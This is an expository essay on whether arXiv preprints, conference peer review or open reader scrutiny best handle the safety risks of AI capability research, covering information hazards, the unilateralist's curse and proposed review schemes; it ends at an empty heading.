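# Preprints, peer review and the safety scrutiny of AI capability results

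## How AI results become public, and who checks them

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it. In peer review, a journal or conference asks independent experts to assess a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Most AI preprints go to arXiv, a free online repository founded in 1991 that holds more than three million papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields. Volunteer moderators check each submission briefly, and the paper usually goes online a day or so later. Peer review takes months, and some papers never pass it.

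Some of these papers report capability results, meaning findings that an AI system can do something new or methods that make systems able to do more. Much of this work is dual-use, which means it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Researchers disagree about the effects of posting such papers immediately. Some argue that it spreads risky methods before anyone can prepare for them, and others that it skips referees who might have noticed a danger. Defenders of preprints answer that a whole field of readers examines a public paper better than a handful of referees can. Much of the dispute is about who examines a paper, when they do so, and what they look for.

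### What authors release, and what a reviewer can check

Suppose a university group trains a language model that finds more security holes in software than any earlier model. If the group publishes only the claim and the scores that support it, rivals then know that the result is possible and worth attempting. If it also publishes the method (the training data, steps and settings), a competent team with enough computing power can repeat the work. The group can also publish the code or the model's weights, the trained parameters that make the model run. Anyone may download, run and alter open weights, so a person who could never have trained the model can use it the same day. A paper on arXiv includes the claim and usually much of the method, but code and weights are mostly hosted on other sites, which arXiv's moderators don't moderate.

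Reviewers can check an AI capability result for validity and for hazard. In a validity check, the reviewer asks whether the result is true and fairly reported, for example whether the test problems had leaked into the training data or whether the group compared its model with weak rivals. In a hazard check, the reviewer asks whether releasing the result could help someone do harm, and how the authors could limit that, perhaps by holding back the model's weights or warning the makers of the affected software. Passing one check is little evidence of passing the other. A valid result can still be dangerous, and a referee who confirms that a method works has also confirmed that it would work for an attacker. The two checks can also lead to conflicting requests, since a reviewer who doubts the result will want all the code and data, while one who fears misuse may want the authors to leave some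 of it out.

### From draft to conference

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, whose programme committees organise peer review. The three largest general AI conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) followed submissions to ICML 2023, which had a typical calendar. Submissions closed in late January. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, authors replied to the criticism, reviewers could revise their scores, and the organisers then accepted or rejected the paper. The conference opened on 23 July, about six months after the deadline. Groups whose papers are rejected usually submit to another conference and wait again.

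arXiv works to a different clock. Its help page *Availability of submissions* gives the timetable: a paper that arrives before 14:00 US Eastern time, Monday to Thursday, normally goes public at 20:00 the same day, unless a moderator holds it. Friday's papers appear on Sunday or Monday evening. Actual waits come close to this. Across some 64,000 papers from 2015 to 2026, the median wait in arXiv's artificial intelligence category was one working day, and nine papers in ten appeared within two. The figures were the same, in a much smaller sample, for cryptography and security, the category where many descriptions of new attacks appear. Some subjects move more slowly: in Computers and Society, one paper in ten waited 21 working days or more. These numbers leave out the papers that moderators declined.

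Research groups decide for themselves when to make their work public, and many do so before peer review is finished. Su and colleagues found that over 25% of ICML 2023 submissions were on arXiv before the deadline, and over 50% were there before the conference released the reviews. Earlier figures look higher. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang et al., 2021) matched 1,158 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2020 with papers on arXiv and found that 948 of them, or 82%, had gone up before the conference announced its decisions. That percentage excludes submissions that never reached arXiv, and Wang et al. stopped collecting data in February 2020, too soon to include papers from the last year that were posted late.

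Most papers accepted by the big AI conferences end up on arXiv. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 79% to 84% of papers had an arXiv version at each of three conferences in each year from 2022 to 2024, though this includes papers posted after acceptance. Preprints are less common in computer security, a neighbouring field with its own large conferences. The survey *TopVenues* (2026) found a matching preprint for 742 of 2,537 papers (29.2%) from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and 2025. Where a preprint existed, it appeared a median of 154 days before the conference. Computing research can evidently function without early posting on the scale seen in AI, which is thus a custom of that field.

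Papers also continue to circulate after rejection. Su and colleagues counted citations over the sixteen months after ICML 2023 opened. Of the 22 submissions in their data with more than 150 citations, seven had either been rejected by ICML or left the process before a decision. Some of these were probably accepted later by another conference.

### Why authors do not wait

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 people in AI and human-computer interaction, eight of them students, about their preprinting habits. Five posted every paper they wrote, two had never posted one, and the rest fell in between. This small, hand-picked sample cannot show how common preprinting is. Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually appear in a peer-reviewed venue. On that estimate, nearly a quarter never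 do, so their readers have no referee's verdict to rely on.

The interviews are more useful for understanding why people post preprints. Thirteen of the 15 interviewees mentioned visibility, since a conference releases hundreds or thousands of papers at once and a preprint gets read before the others come out. Nine described posting as the norm, and one had picked it up from her adviser without the two ever discussing it. Many wanted a dated record of an idea. One doctoral student recalled two very similar papers that were posted two days apart; if either team had waited for a conference, it would have lost its claim to novelty. Others had in mind job applications, or readers outside universities who cannot pay for journals.

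Dissatisfaction with peer review pushed in the same direction. Seven participants complained about the wait, including an associate professor whose paper spent two years in review and was rejected after a minor revision. Eleven complained that reviews were poor or too strict. Yet ten of the 15 also worried about the lack of quality control on preprint servers, and a professor with more than 30 years' experience said there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv". Most thought neither preprints nor refereed papers were better overall. The drawbacks of preprints that Zhou and colleagues report are weak recognition, poor quality control, the risk of being scooped and the loss of anonymity in review. Misuse is not among them, but the questions were about careers and publishing culture, so its absence is only weak evidence that researchers do not think about it.

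Delay also matters more in AI than in slower fields, because the models being studied go out of date. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured how old the tested model was when each study evaluating language models came out. The median was 218 days for preprints, about 505 for journal articles and 509 for conference proceedings. Refereeing accounts for only part of the gap, since the models in journal articles were already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. The preprints and refereed studies are also different papers, and authors who choose journals may work more slowly. Still, a reader who relied only on refereed studies would typically be learning about models released well over a year earlier.

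### What arXiv's moderators look for

arXiv's moderators are volunteers who hold the highest degree in their field. They look at each submission before it goes public, and arXiv says plainly that this is not peer review and that moderators cannot give authors feedback. Their first concern is scholarly form: a paper should have properly prepared sections, figures and references, and should keep to professional language and a fairly neutral tone. They also consider whether the work is original and significant enough to interest its field, and may decline course projects, research proposals, news and political statements. They can move a paper to a more suitable category. They may turn away plagiarised or falsified content and serious misrepresentation of data or of the authors' affiliations.

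The last of these grounds overlaps slightly with a validity check. A moderator may spot an invented affiliation or an absurd table, but nobody reruns the experiment.

None of arXiv's listed grounds for declining or removing a paper concerns whether its method could help someone attack a computer network, make a weapon or strip the safeguards from a model. The closest is a passage on images, which allows arXiv to decline or remove a paper whose pictures are likely to cause egregious offence, such as obscene or violent ones. arXiv describes its list as incomplete and reserves the right to decline or remove any content, so a moderator who was alarmed by a submission would have the authority to stop it. But the published criteria include no instruction to look for dangerous methods, and no warning to authors that anyone might. Our invented group's paper on finding software holes, which is original,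 honest and well prepared, would satisfy every stated requirement, and once arXiv announced it, it would become part of the permanent record.

### Rising volume and new rules

The volunteers who moderate arXiv have less and less time for each paper. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, reports a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, compared with about 30,000 in all of 2023. arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023, and the same number would have faced nearly 200 papers each in September 2026.

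Growth has been steepest in AI. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's recent policies, submissions to the artificial intelligence category (cs.AI in arXiv's code) rose more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026. Gault (2026), a reporter for the news site 404 Media, applies the sixfold figure to computer science as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with a total that only doubled. Boboris names AI writing tools as one cause of the increase. These tools speed up real research but also make it easy to produce thin papers, or several papers from a single study.

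arXiv has answered with a series of restrictions. In October 2025 it announced, in *Attention Authors* (2025), that survey articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before their authors submit them. Surveys had become one of the easiest things to produce with a language model, and many amounted to little more than annotated bibliographies, as The Decoder, a news site on AI, reported. arXiv lacks the staff to check quality in depth, so it borrowed the judgement of outside referees. Ordinary research papers stayed exempt. For hazard the effect is rather odd: a position paper that warns of a dangerous technique must now wait for referees, while the paper that introduces the technique can go up the next day.

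In January 2026 arXiv began to require that new authors get an endorsement from an established one; until then an academic email address had been enough. In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include references to papers that do not exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. He wrote that after the ban, authors would need a reputable peer-reviewed venue to accept their further papers before submitting them to arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder practice to the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026), in which this condition applies in a number of cases and typically lapses after three refereed papers. He also said that rejections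 had risen, and that the number of papers held back for a closer look had risen faster.

The broadest measure, which took effect on 1 October 2026, limits submitters in every subject to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi objects that it makes the pace of the scientific record depend on how much time volunteers can spare, and notes that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit.

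These rules may well improve the average paper, and they give moderators a little more time for each one, but none of them directs moderators to look for hazards. A laboratory that posts one careful paper a year on a risky method will not reach the monthly limit or be punished for invented references. Dietterich told Gault that good papers can now wait days or weeks for moderation because a small share of authors submit so many bad ones. But the wait depends on the queue and on doubts about quality, so a dangerous paper is no more likely to be held than a harmless one.

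## The case that instant publication spreads dangerous methods

People who consider the immediate posting of AI methods dangerous argue that some true information does harm once it is public, and that authors who decide alone will release such information too often.

### How true information does harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of his categories fit a paper that describes a method. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea creates an idea hazard if a capable developer can work out the details alone, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. Singling out an especially potent option creates an attention hazard,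 even if the option was already public.

The hypothetical university group's model for finding software holes could create all three kinds of hazard. The weights and code are data. Even just announcing that the training recipe works would give other developers the idea, and press coverage would bring it to attackers' attention. Keeping the weights private would therefore remove only part of the hazard. Bostrom warns that secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is valuable.

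Nobody can take a publication back, which makes the danger more serious. Bostrom quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project, on the physicists' "knowledge which they cannot lose". Software is also hard to take back. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, gives the example of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into nude pictures. Its developers stopped selling it shortly after release, but people could still use it on other websites. An author who withdraws a preprint from arXiv marks it as no longer supported, but the earlier versions stay online.

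### Preprint servers and the choices in a release

Hagendorff, an AI ethicist at the University of Tübingen when the paper came out, wanted machine learning to adopt publication limits like those that computer security and biology already had. Under one proposal, authors and journal editors would assess a paper's risks before publication, and editors could reject it or ask for a delayed or staged release. Hagendorff noted that this plan would miss companies, which do research outside the academic publication process, and anyone else who posts to a preprint server instead.

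To illustrate the second gap, Hagendorff cites a 2019 article by Maurice Chiodo and Toby Clifton on ethics in mathematics. They report that when mathematicians are asked whether they would publish a dangerous algorithm, such as one that breaks encryption by factoring large numbers quickly, they typically answer, "I would publish it on arXiv immediately." Hagendorff concludes that preprint servers can impede responsible disclosure, the custom in computer security of holding back the description of a flaw until a fix exists. For some AI methods no fix may ever exist, and in those cases Hagendorff thinks researchers should sometimes not publish at all. The evidence is thin, since Chiodo and Clifton report a typical answer rather than survey results, and the question was hypothetical.

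The concern has since become less hypothetical. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies therefore chose differently from Chiodo and Clifton's mathematicians, though nothing on arXiv would have stopped them from posting their results.

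Researchers can publish part of their work instead of all or none of it. Hagendorff ranks the forms of release by how much they help a stranger reuse the work, from least to most: a bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode, a detailed paper, training data, a trained model, source code and a finished product. Each step lowers the skill needed for misuse. The makers of Pluribus, a poker program that beat professionals in 2019, stopped at pseudocode to protect online poker. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019 while it watched for abuse, and reported minimal evidence of any. Hagendorff doubted that watching online forums would reveal covert or future misuse.

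Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, separate three choices that such cases combine: what to release (content), when (timing) and to whom (distribution). Our group could publish its scores immediately, describe the method after software makers had fixed the vulnerabilities, and give the weights only to laboratories it trusts. On a preprint server, researchers can choose what goes into the paper, but everyone gets it at the same time.

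Whittlestone and Ovadya trace the dispute to differing beliefs about how great the risks are, how well restriction works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. They do not say which papers to hold back. They warn that secrecy also carries a risk, since it could hand control of AI to a few wealthy groups and nations. They also note that few papers are fully open, because researchers already leave out code, data or models for practical and commercial reasons.

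### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a set of well-meaning groups will release too much even if each judges fairly well.

Suppose that N groups have each developed the same method, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group studies the question and publishes only if it thinks the benefits are greater. A group wrongly reaches that verdict with probability p, so it holds back with probability 1 − p. If the groups err independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

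P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Groups with the method | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99% |

If ten groups decide independently and each correctly withholds a dangerous method 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one will publish it. With 50 groups, the chance is 92%, even if none of them acts selfishly. For a beneficial method, a few overcautious groups make no difference if another one publishes.

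The worse the method, the smaller p is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each group's estimate equals the method's true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single group wrongly judges the method beneficial about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four groups releases it is roughly even. The earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm lies beyond it. The curse does not arise for a method so plainly catastrophic that nobody could think it safe, and it matters most for methods on which careful people disagree.

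Bostrom and colleagues cite the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and printed it because they believed that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong, but its decision alone was enough to undo the four governments' restraint.

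arXiv puts AI groups in the same position. If 49 of them have shelved a method and the fiftieth submits it, arXiv's moderators have no instruction to stop it. In effect the least cautious group decides for all 50. A hazard check would put a second judgement in the way. Suppose the checkers were no wiser than the authors and passed 5% of harmful methods, but erred independently of them and treated every version of a method alike. The chance that the server posted the method would fall from 92% to under 5%. Authors could still put it on their own website, so the benefit depends on whether delay really contains a method.

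Real groups also don't err independently. They read the same papers, and their members often trained in the same laboratories. If all 50 made identical mistakes, they would act as one group and the chance of release would be 5%. If they fell into five camps of ten, with identical errors within each camp, it would be 23%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting among the groups, a remedy that Bostrom and colleagues suggest, less effective. A majority of five groups will wrongly approve the method about once in 900 cases if they err independently, but once in 20 if their errors are identical. A shared culture may also raise p. In a field where people post nearly everything, each group may be inclined to judge its own method safe, and the last column of the table may then be more accurate.

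Nobody has measured p, but researchers visibly differ in what they release. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 27 released their source code or prompts. Papers that acknowledged possible misuse released this material more often (19 of 31) than papers that did not (8 of 23). The survey does not demonstrate the curse, because the papers covered different systems and some releases may have been wise, but it does show the spread of judgements on which the curse depends.

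The number of groups, N, is also uncertain, and for the newest methods it may be closer to two than to 50. With two groups and a 5% chance (p) that each releases the method, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. At least two companies knew of cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026, and they wrote in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

A group can correct for the curse without consulting others by setting a higher threshold for publication. In one version of the model, a lone group should publish whenever it estimates that doing so has positive value. With two groups, each should require an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, above 1. But to set its threshold, a group has to guess how many others have the method. Asking them is awkward because the group may not know who they are, and the question could reveal the idea.

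### Methods that make AI more capable

Most of these examples involve a reader who means harm, but some recent writers fear papers that would be dangerous even if every reader meant well. The most sweeping statement of this fear is *Why a research ban?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It traces today's language models to a single 2017 paper, which described an algorithm that made it practical to train them on specialised chips. It argues that further advances of that sort could let people train very powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, and that governments could then no longer prevent superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at every mental task) by controlling chips. The page therefore calls for laws against publishing new AI algorithms, which it guesses would deter perhaps 99.9% of people, with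 the police dealing with the rest. A legal ban is an implicit answer to the curse, since voluntary restraint fails if one group defects.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has put a similar rule into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article VIII would cover training methods that greatly raise general capability or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". An international body would review some of this research, and states would ban the rest, including the sharing of results. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

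The argument for such a broad ban depends on the premise that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, and a reader who rejects that premise has little reason to accept the ban. The argument also applies to any kind of publication, not just preprints. The 2017 paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference within months of its preprint, and a referee checking it for errors had no reason to stop it.

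Milder versions of the case do not depend on that premise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be "sensitive to share". *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that future AI systems that do research themselves could produce dangerous knowledge so fast that its spread becomes "potentially irreversible". It suggests structured access, in which researchers use such a system under supervision and lose access if they misuse it.

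### Credit, careers and free inquiry

The main objection is that science depends on prompt publication. A group that waits may lose its claim to a finding if another group publishes first. Hagendorff concedes that delay harms authors' reputations and career prospects, and that others cannot easily replicate unpublished results. Free inquiry is also at stake. Bostrom suggests that the best argument for uncompromising openness may itself be an information hazard: once scholars allow convenient exceptions to telling the truth, the norm may not survive. Secrecy has also often served insiders' interests.

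Bostrom and colleagues also admit that much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. They reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past scholars were often too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse usefully offset their deference. Modern science rewards originality and being first, so it may have little deference left to offset. On that reading, the rewards that discourage delay also make rash publication more likely.

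Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually contain the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. Armstrong makes exceptions for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and expected future AI to fall under all three. A preprint also has no equivalent of the drug's later trials, because readers can see it as soon as it is posted.

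The usual reply to the objection is that only a small class of papers needs delay. Hagendorff would leave foundational machine learning alone and restrict a few applied strands. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls for controlled sharing of test materials only where publishing them would materially raise a risk such as misuse. Anthropic appears to draw a similar line. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms in detail and noted that neither affected any system in use. The company withheld the methods for the December weaknesses, which did affect live systems.

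Authors whose results fall in the restricted class could still keep some of the credit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes graded levels of disclosure, in which authors may redact dangerous details, share them only with vetted researchers, or register that a result exists and publish it when the risk has fallen. A dated registration would establish priority, but rivals would also learn from it that the result is possible, which is again an idea hazard.

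Someone must still pick out the papers that need delay, and authors' misjudgements cause the problem in the first place. Outside screeners would have to check every submission, and arXiv received roughly 40,000 in September 2026. If one in a thousand needed delay, that would be about 40 papers, and screeners who wrongly stopped just 1% of the harmless ones would hold up some 400 more.

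## The case that preprints skip a safety check worth having

Some researchers would rather ask referees to spot dangerous AI papers than build a new screening service for arXiv, because peer review already puts expert readers in front of thousands of AI papers a year. Referees understand the methods, and they read a paper before a conference commits to publishing it. According to *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, formal publication still leads to jobs, tenure, grants and prestige. Authors who want these have a reason to make the changes referees ask for. On this view, preprints make this check ineffective, because a referee who notices a danger in a paper already on arXiv can influence only the official version.

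### Asking referees to consider harm

In *It's Time to Do Something*, first published as a blog post in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their inventions and ignore the harms. They wanted referees to insist that every paper discuss its likely negative effects as rigorously as its positive ones and suggest technology or policy to reduce the harm. Individual referees could do this without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

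Under the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, referees could reject a paper for misrepresenting its harms, but not for being harmful. The hypothetical group with a model for finding software holes would have to admit that criminals could use it, and could then publish the training recipe in full. Even when authors and referees agree that a paper will do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues concluded that conferences should publish it, though hiring and promotion committees should count a habit of such work against a researcher. They were stricter about grant proposals, on the grounds that taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them. They also suggested that authors might at first have to address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage, so a danger that no journalist had yet noticed might not come up at all.

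The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) goes further and would let referees block a paper because of its risks. The institute, a non-profit, drew up six recommendations after two workshops held with the Partnership on AI. The most detailed is a scoring scheme in which a conference would list the risks a model might pose and weight each by severity. Every referee would score each risk from 0 to 5 for likelihood, multiply the scores by the weights and add up the results. If the average across referees passed a set threshold, the conference could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under much stricter requirements.

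Averaging referees' scores can hide a risk that only one of them recognizes. Suppose the list gives attacks on software a weight of 5 and loss of privacy a weight of 3. A referee who knows computer security scores our group's paper 4 and 2 on these risks, for a total of 26. Two referees who don't know the subject give it 1 and 1, for a total of 8 each. The average is 14, so the paper would pass under a threshold of 20, although the only referee who understood the danger scored it well above that. Sending a paper to outside experts whenever a single referee scores it high would avoid this, but it would also cause more false alarms.

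The Partnership on AI's white paper divides safety review between two groups. Ordinary referees would judge only whether the authors had thought seriously about consequences, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A separate multidisciplinary panel would examine papers that someone had flagged as risky but that otherwise deserved acceptance, and would look for a way to publish them in some form. It might ask the authors to cut certain details, release the work in stages or give the code only to vetted people. The Partnership on AI warned conferences not to base the decision on the authors' own list of risks, because authors who expected a candid list to lead to rejection would leave out the worst risks.

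Conferences adopted the mildest parts of all this. In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a broader impact statement, and ICLR introduced a code of ethics for its 2021 conference. Some NeurIPS authors took "broader impact" to mean benefits, as it usually does in American grant applications, while others wrote only about risks. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and negative effects on society. Some conferences now also send flagged papers to ethics reviewers, which is a partial version of the separate panel. No large AI conference appears to have adopted the Montreal scoring scheme.

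### What researchers said they wanted

These proposals had support among the people they would affect. In a survey that appeared in 2021, a strong majority of 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences thought that machine-learning institutions should review work before publication to assess its potential harms. The survey appeared more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and opinion may have changed since. The result is also weak evidence about preprints, because a researcher could favour such a review and still expect to post on arXiv whenever a paper was ready.

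A newer survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), asked experts to rate safety practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), internal review before publication averaged 1.69 across 51 responses, and at least half of the respondents gave it the top mark. That was slightly below the 1.90 average for assessing a model's risks before deployment. Specialists in AI governance are probably keener on such checks than the average author. They were also endorsing review by the company that did the work, not by a conference.

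### Unreviewed claims that pass for settled ones

Preprints can also gain authority by looking like refereed articles. In *Preprints Serve the Anti-science Agenda*, a guest post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Green (2025) objects that journalists use them as if they were refereed and readers easily miss the small print. Green adds that other scientists seldom correct preprints in public, citing a 2020 study of bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, in which only 7% of preprints had received any comments. Green founded a journal with its own form of peer review and admits the bias. The 7% figure also comes from outside AI, and in AI much of the criticism appears on social media or in rival preprints.

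One reader answered Green with a list of studies that compare preprints with their refereed versions. In one of them, on papers from the COVID-19 pandemic, 17.2% of abstracts had major changes to their conclusions. Both sides can use that number, since about five in six abstracts had no major change, but anyone who had acted on the others would have relied on conclusions that their authors later revised.

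Unreviewed AI preprints have also drawn wide attention. *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2023 preprint in which researchers at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's model GPT-4. By January 2024 it had 1,183 citations. Another 2023 preprint reported that ChatGPT's performance had worsened over time. Major news outlets covered it, even though other researchers pointed out that ChatGPT's code scored better once they removed some new text around it. Investors react to unreviewed work too. Nvidia's share price fell steeply in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with a preprint, months before Nature published a refereed version, although the model itself surely mattered more to investors than the paper.

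Citations can make an unchecked claim look established. Suppose our group's preprint overstates how many software holes its model finds. Five later preprints mention the figure as background, and a sixth cites those five. An official who reads the sixth will see an apparent consensus that rests on one untested result. Company reports are especially prone to this, because many companies never submit them to a journal or conference. The report on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, is a preprint with more than 11,000 citations.

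*Preprinting in AI Ethics* adds that journals have requirements besides accuracy, such as ethics approval and a conflict-of-interest statement. A company that wants the prestige of a top journal therefore has a reason to meet standards that otherwise bind only universities. It loses that reason if the field treats preprints as equal to journal articles.

These complaints mostly support a validity check. A false claim can do harm, for instance if a government spends its security budget on defences against an AI attack that doesn't work, but a referee who found the error would prevent that without considering misuse. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* proposes guidelines with the same emphasis. Authors should consider whether their unreviewed findings might misdirect policy, add to the hype about AI or put people off a useful technology, but the guidelines do not cover whether the method could help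 an attacker.

The authority that peer review gives a paper may be harmful when its results are true and dangerous. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that general readers scrutinise research less once a journal or institution has approved it, and that a paper that journals reject will probably get little attention. A referee who approves a dangerous method because the experiments are sound may therefore help it spread.

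### What has to hold for review to protect anyone

Even if referees are the right people to look for hazards, their review keeps a hazardous method from becoming public only under three conditions. The review has to finish before the authors release the paper. The referees have to look for hazards and recognise them. And if the referees stop the paper or ask the authors to remove part of it, the authors have to keep the original private.

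The first condition often fails in AI, where many authors post on arXiv before the reviews come out. Computer security researchers post far fewer preprints, but a single AI conference that refused papers already on arXiv would probably lose authors to its rivals. Six months of private review would also keep a method from attackers for that long, which some people would count as a gain, but authors could get the same delay without referees by waiting to post.

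Whether the second condition holds depends on which referees a conference chooses and what it asks them to check. Programme committees choose referees who can judge a method but may know little about crime, weapons or network defence. The Partnership on AI conceded that the review system was already stretched and that most researchers have more reason to write papers than to review them. It also worried that a cursory check could give authors and readers a false sense of security. Referees may also not share the fears of those who want the check. In a survey that compared AI researchers' opinions with the public's, only 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. The other 97% don't necessarily dismiss it, but a referee with other worries may well pass the kind of paper that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban. A careful list of possible misuses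 in a paper also gives attackers ideas, so the Partnership on AI suggested that referees could see the full list and readers a redacted version.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute saw the difficulty with the third condition, which is that researchers whose work a journal considers too risky might publicise it elsewhere, out of reach of mainstream criticism. It called this a "black market" for research, but thought it unlikely because work that no respected venue will publish does little for a researcher's career. That argument was never strong in AI and has become weaker, because researchers can now earn a reputation on arXiv alone. Several of the most-cited submissions to ICML 2023 never passed its review, and the Qwen2.5 report received thousands of citations without peer review.

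Authors can also submit a rejected paper to another conference. Suppose the referees at each conference independently have a 70% chance of recognising the danger in a paper that is otherwise good enough to publish. If its authors submit it to three conferences in turn, all three will catch the danger only about 34% of the time (0.7³), so the paper has about a 66% chance of getting past at least one. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with conferences in place of research groups. The Montreal institute wanted authors to reveal where else they had submitted a paper and why it failed, and wanted publishers to keep a record of papers rejected for their risks. Programme committees could share such a record in confidence, because a public one would be an attention hazard, drawing notice to the methods that experts found most alarming.

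Concerns about quality, by contrast, are a reason to publish rejected papers. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias* (2025) found that about 70% of the researchers it surveyed thought that releasing rejected manuscripts with their authors' names could deter careless AI-written submissions. Only about 27% supported releasing all rejected manuscripts. A conference that released them all to deter bad submissions would also publish those its referees had rejected as dangerous, unless it made an exception for them.

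Review contains a dangerous paper only if all three conditions hold, so their rates multiply. Suppose half of all dangerous papers reach referees before they are public, referees catch 70% of those, and half of the authors whose papers are caught keep the work private. Review would then contain 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 18%, of the dangerous papers. These figures are invented, but raising any one of them to 100% would still bring the total to at most 35%.

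A check inside the laboratory meets the first and third conditions more easily, because the institution that does the checking can also control the release. An internal check can happen earlier, too. According to a research summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, computer scientists usually think about harmful outcomes in hindsight, for example when a venue asks for an ethics statement, and by then it is too late to change course. The Partnership on AI wanted research leaders to raise possible harms while an idea was still taking shape, so that conferences would rarely need to withhold anything. But an internal check lacks independence, because reviewers who work for the same company as the authors may share their assumptions and their interest in publishing.

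## The case that open publication gives the best scrutiny

Defenders of preprints argue that the best scrutiny comes from readers outside the laboratory and the programme committee. A paper posted online with its code and data can attract hundreds of readers, who can rerun the experiments, argue in public and take as long as they like. On this view, keeping a paper private while three referees spend a few weeks on it only delays better scrutiny.

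### How readers check a paper

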